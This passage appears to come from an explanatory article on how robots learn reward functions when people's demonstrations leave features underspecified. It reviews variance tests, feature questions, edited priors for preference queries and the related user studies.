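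| Person | θ (laptop, height) | β (laptop, height) | Products | Chance that she demonstrates A | Best trajectory for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about the laptop | (1, 0) | (3, 3) | (3, 0) | 95% | A |
| Cares more about height, but forgets it | (1, 2) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 95% | B |

The two people want different things, but no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. Fixing the length of θ removed the ambiguity when there was a single β, but it doesn't here, because a separate β for each feature can offset any change in that feature's weight.

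To tell the two people apart, the robot has to change one of the factors. If it asks each of them to pay attention to height, the second value of β should rise. The product stays zero for the person who doesn't care about height, but becomes positive for the one who forgot it.

### Finding the features that vary too much

The robot can't ask about every feature, so it needs to identify the doubtful ones. Merker and colleagues start from the observation that a feature the person is controlling usually varies little across demonstrations. The numbers in this invented example are the cup's average distance in centimetres over five demonstrations.

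| Feature | Five demonstrations | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the laptop | 30, 31, 29, 30, 30 | 0.5 |
| Distance to the person | 20, 45, 30, 60, 35 | 232.5 |

Whether 232.5 is a lot depends on the feature and the scene, so the researchers use simulated demonstrations to estimate what to expect. For each possible set of features, they generate 20 demonstrations from a simulated person who attends to those features and ignores the rest. They repeatedly draw ten of these at random and record how much each feature varies. This gives two reference distributions for each feature, one for people who attend to it and one for people who ignore it.

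The robot then uses Bayes' rule to find the set of features the person most probably ignored. Suppose a variance of 232.5 is ten times as likely for someone who ignores the distance to herself as for someone who attends to it. If ignoring and attending were equally probable beforehand, the probability that she ignored it is now about 91%.

Irrelevant features vary widely too, because nobody is controlling them. The robot therefore first uses a language model, GPT-5.2, to remove features that the model classifies as irrelevant to the task. The prompt asks whether a typical person would expect a clearly bad outcome if the robot ignored the feature, and tells the model to answer no if this is unclear. This should prevent questions about the distance to an apple. It could also prevent a question that an unusual user needs, for example if she wants the robot to keep away from an uncapped marker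 because it might stain her sketchbook.

The variance test works poorly when the scene gives the person no chance to show what she wants, which is one of the causes of underspecification that Merker and colleagues list. If she sits at the far end of the room in every demonstration, her distance from the cup varies little, whether or not she attends to that distance. Reference distributions simulated for that scene would both be narrow, so the robot couldn't learn much from a low variance.

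### Asking for another demonstration

Once the robot has picked a doubtful feature, such as distance to the laptop, it tells the person that it is uncertain how to handle that feature and asks her to do the task again with a focus on it. It then learns from both sets of demonstrations. In the original set, β is low for the doubtful feature and high for the others, and in the new set this is reversed. The new demonstrations therefore mostly determine the weight of the doubtful feature, and the old ones determine the other weights.

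This relies on the person being about as careful with the named feature as she was with the others before. The robot can infer only the product of β and θ from demonstrations, so if she is twice as careful once the robot has named the feature, it will estimate that feature's weight at twice the correct value relative to the others.

Merker and colleagues first tested the method in simulation. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations of the coffee task while ignoring one or two of its four features, then gave up to five more demonstrations on request. To score a learned reward, the researchers averaged the true reward of the 20 test trajectories it ranked highest and expressed that average as a share of the range of true rewards in the test set.

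With one ignored feature, the method did better than asking about randomly chosen features in all four cases, and came close to a version that knew which feature the person had ignored. There was less to gain when the person ignored the cup's height, because trajectories that did well on the other three features tended to do well on height too. With two ignored features, the method still did better, but how much better depended on the pair. It also did at least as well as the random questions after the researchers added four irrelevant objects and the language-model filter.

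These simulations favour the method. The simulated person either attends to a feature reliably or ignores it completely, and the researchers built the reference distributions on the same assumption. When the robot asks for new demonstrations, the person attends only to the named features, as the learning step assumes.

The results were less clear with real people. In a study with 12 participants and a real robot arm, the robot asked for three new demonstrations at a time in one of three ways. It gave no guidance, first performed the path it currently rated best, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Everyone tried all three, once with distance to a person as the uncertain feature and once with distance to the laptop. The robot combined the new demonstrations with a fixed set of initial ones.

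When the robot named the feature, the score rose by 0.021 on average, or about 2% of the range. It fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after the robot performed its path (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < 0.001).

However, the researchers used the different β values only when the robot had named the feature. Without those values, the demonstrations from that condition lowered the score by 0.017, about as much as those from the other conditions. When the researchers used the different β values in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). So most of the measured benefit came from knowing which feature the person was attending to, and there is little evidence that the demonstrations themselves were better.

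Merker and colleagues argue that the robot can justify those β values only if it has directed the person's attention. Participants' reports support this. They mostly said they had emphasised the feature the robot named, but after watching the robot's path, they often misjudged what it had failed to understand.

Participants also interpreted the request differently. Some took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" to mean that they should demonstrate a safe working distance, and others that they should stay as far away as possible. As a result, they differed more from one another on the named feature than in the other conditions. In the task about distance to a person, the standard deviation between participants was 0.099, compared with 0.022 without guidance. If the robot pooled demonstrations from several users, it could mistake this disagreement for a lack of attention.

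Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce workload (p = 0.480). Five participants preferred having the feature named, five preferred to see the robot's path first, and two preferred no guidance. Some of those who preferred to see the path said correcting a concrete movement was easier than starting from scratch.

The study doesn't test two parts of the method. The researchers chose the feature the robot named, so it was always the right one, and the results don't show whether the variance test works on real people's demonstrations. The robot also asks about a feature to find out whether a person doesn't care about it or just wasn't paying attention to it. But the researchers told all the participants that all four features mattered, so nobody was indifferent to the one the robot asked about.

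### Asking whether a feature matters

A robot could find out more directly whether a person is indifferent to a feature by naming it and asking whether it matters, before asking for any demonstrations. Merker and colleagues suggest this as an extension. Cakmak and Thomaz had already studied such questions in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (2012).

The first study looked at what people ask when they are the learners. Twelve people watched two videos of each of four simple tasks, such as stacking coloured circles, and then asked the experimenter about them. They asked about 41 questions each. Of these, 82% were about features of the task, and only 4% were requests for another demonstration. Among the questions about features, 28% were about whether something mattered at all. Most of the others were about whether a feature had to have, or could have, a certain value.

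In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot to pour cereal, add salt and pour a soft drink. Thirteen thought its questions about features were the smartest, though more people found it easiest to judge whether a movement was correct. Answering a question about a feature took 7 seconds on average, or about 4 seconds excluding cases where participants didn't understand the question. Giving a new demonstration took 24 seconds.

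These results suggest that asking about features is natural and takes little effort, but the researchers had scripted the robot's questions. A yes-or-no answer can also leave out too much. One participant couldn't say whether the robot was allowed to pour from different heights, because it depended on the situation. And if a person says that distance to the laptop matters, the answer doesn't specify how much.

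Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, get at the amount by adding a question to each preference query. After the person picks one of two trajectories, the robot asks which feature was most responsible for her choice. They model the answer as

P(feature i) ∝ exp(β θᵢ |Φᵢ(first) − Φᵢ(second)|)

so she is most likely to name the feature with the largest product of weight and difference. (This works as long as no weight is negative.) Suppose her weights are 0.8 on distance to the laptop and 0.6 on distance to herself, and the two paths differ by 1 on the first and by 2 on the second. The products are 0.8 and 1.2, so with β = 2 she names the distance to herself 69% of the time. If the robot knew that she never made mistakes, this answer would tell it that her weight on that distance is more than half her weight on distance to the laptop.

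In simulations with seven driving features, the extra question helped the robot find the true weights faster, even when the simulated people made mistakes. In a study, ten people each answered 20 queries with the extra question and 20 without it. When they compared the resulting driving styles in new scenes, they chose the one learned with the extra question 74% of the time. Because the extra question required more answers for the same number of queries, the study doesn't show which method makes better use of a person's time.

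Basu and colleagues also let people say "I don't know" to the question about features. In a simulation with one set of true weights, this raised the probability the robot assigned to weights close to the true ones from 0.6 to 0.8. But when the robot also tried to predict who would skip the question and chose its queries accordingly, that probability was only 0.23. Their rule for choosing queries apparently worked badly with this more realistic model of the person.

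In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the robot also learns from what the person leaves out. The person chooses between two options, says which she prefers on individual features, and describes in words which features were important. The robot treats the features she doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice. It can then swap their values between the two options and assume she would still choose the same one. With five unmentioned features, one answer can produce up to 31 more comparisons.

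In a test of this, 36 people chose between mushrooms with six features, such as colour and smell. Rewards learned from these answers were more accurate than rewards learned from the choices alone, especially when only a few features mattered. Participants who described the important features didn't find the task significantly harder or take significantly longer than those who only made choices. A third group, who compared the mushrooms on individual features without describing what was important, did find the task harder and took longer.

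The researchers gave the participants the weights and trained them to calculate scores, so the participants had no preferences of their own to overlook. In someone's home, treating an unmentioned feature as irrelevant could cause the problem that Merker and colleagues are trying to fix. If a person forgot to mention the distance to her body, this would produce many artificial comparisons in which that distance doesn't matter. Peng and colleagues limit this risk by swapping only the values in the two options she saw, so they don't assume that the feature is irrelevant in general. If the two paths pass her at 50 and 52 cm, the swap does little harm, but if they pass at 10 and 50 cm, it could teach the robot something false.

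### Aiming preference queries at the doubtful features

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues object to asking for more demonstrations, because the person has already struggled to demonstrate the feature in doubt. Their robot asks preference queries about that feature instead.

The usual way to combine demonstrations and queries is to learn a distribution over the weights from the demonstrations and use it as the prior for the queries. This works badly when a feature is underspecified. The robot usually assumes that the person attended to every feature, so it takes wide variation in this one as evidence that she doesn't care about it, and may become confident of a wrong weight. It then has to use its first queries to correct the mistake.

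The new method changes the prior before the robot asks any questions. It summarises what the robot learned from the demonstrations as a normal distribution, then treats each feature according to its type. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Feature | Kind | Weight after the demonstrations | Weight in the edited prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the laptop | Well taught | 0.7 ± 0.1 | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
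| Distance to the person | Underspecified | 0.0 ± 0.1 | No preferred value |
| Distance to the apple | Irrelevant | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |

The robot uses the same variance test as before to find the well-taught and underspecified features. To find the irrelevant ones, it asks a language model about each feature ten times and follows the majority. The more answers agree that a feature is irrelevant, the narrower the prior on its weight is around zero. The spread for the apple is 0.1 if all ten agree, as in the table, and about 0.13 if only six do.

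The robot then chooses each query by *information gain*, the amount by which it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the weights. Suppose two paths differ only in distance to the laptop. The robot is already fairly sure of that weight, so all its plausible hypotheses predict nearly the same answer and the gain is close to zero. Now suppose the paths differ only in distance to the person, and the robot has two equally probable hypotheses. Under one, she picks the path farther from the person 88% of the time, and under the other, 12%. The expected gain is about 0.47 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit for a choice between two paths. With the edited prior, the robot therefore asks about the doubtful feature without a separate rule for doing so.

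The researchers tested this with simulated people in the coffee task and in a second task where the arm carries a sharp utensil past a stove and a person. Each simulated person left one or two features underspecified. Averaged over all 20 combinations of task and underspecified features, the edited prior gave a 13.0% higher score than the standard method after five queries and an 11.3% higher score after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries in the stove task, when the underspecified features were the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at her.

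Much of the improvement seems to come from discarding the false evidence about underspecified features, because editing only the irrelevant features helped less. But the robot sometimes mistook a well-taught feature for an underspecified one and discarded good evidence. It then started with a lower score than a robot that knew which features were underspecified, and needed some queries to catch up.

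The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask her to focus on it when she compares the two paths. In the simulations with one underspecified feature, the score peaked after a few queries and then declined. The simulated person answered as if no other feature existed, so her answers showed that she wanted the cup further from her but not how much laptop distance she would give up for it. As the robot became surer of the underspecified feature, it gave that feature more weight. The weight vector can't be longer than one, so the other weights had to shrink. If the true weights are 0.8 for the laptop and 0.6 for the person, and the robot raises the second to 0.9, it can't set the first above 0.44. With two underspecified features, the answers helped the robot balance those two, and the score didn't decline in this way.

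In the study with people, however, the explanations clearly helped. Twelve participants answered ten queries about each of two versions of the coffee task, one with distance to the laptop underspecified and the other with distance to the person. Each participant used both the standard and the edited prior, with and without an explanation. After ten queries, both the edited prior (F(1,11) = 126.68, p < 0.001) and the explanation (F(1,11) = 71.92, p < 0.001) had significantly improved the learned reward. Each helped about equally on its own, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects (F(1,11) = 15.33, p = 0.002).

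The difference is probably because the simulated person already weighs all the features correctly without an explanation, so directing her attention can only remove information. A real person may overlook the feature until the robot mentions it. She probably doesn't forget the other features once it does, although one participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

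Explanations also made the queries easier to answer (p = 0.002) and reduced the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But participants didn't significantly prefer them (p = 0.231), and one said they liked balancing the features without such help. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's focus as the robot becomes more certain, but they haven't tested when it should do so.

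These results strongly support the questions themselves, but not a complete system. The researchers told the robot which features were well taught, underspecified or irrelevant. The initial demonstrations came from a simulated person who ignored one feature completely, and the participants answered according to preferences the researchers had assigned them. Neither this study nor the earlier one tested whether the robot could work out from a real person's demonstrations what that person had failed to teach.

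### The right feature has to be on the list already

All these methods assume that the robot's list already contains every feature the person cares about, and none of them adds new features. Peng and colleagues also assume that they can match the person's words to features on the list.

If a feature is missing, the variance test may point to the wrong problem. Suppose the robot can't measure distance to the person, and she guides the cup around her body from many different starting points. The cup's height varies widely because she isn't thinking about it. The robot concludes that height is underspecified and asks her to focus on height. If she answers honestly, the robot will learn more about height but will still carry the cup over her lap.

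Choosing queries by information gain makes a missing feature harder to discover. If two paths match on every known feature, asking a person to compare them has zero expected information gain, so the robot has no reason to ask, even though the answer could reveal the missing feature.

A feature can also have the right name but the wrong definition. Merker and colleagues tried their method on a real robot arm that carried a knife through a kitchen. The robot measured distance to the stove from the centre of the cooktop, so the knife could pass close to the stove's edge and still count as fairly far away. Better evidence about how much weight to give this distance can't correct the error, because the robot needs a different way to measure the distance.

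The people asking questions in the 2012 experiment weren't limited to a fixed list. While learning to sort objects, one of them asked, "Is color the only criterion or are there other requirements?" A robot could similarly ask whether anything matters besides its own features before it asks how much each one matters. If the person says something else does, the robot still has to learn how to measure it, but it has a reason to ask for feature traces instead of another demonstration.
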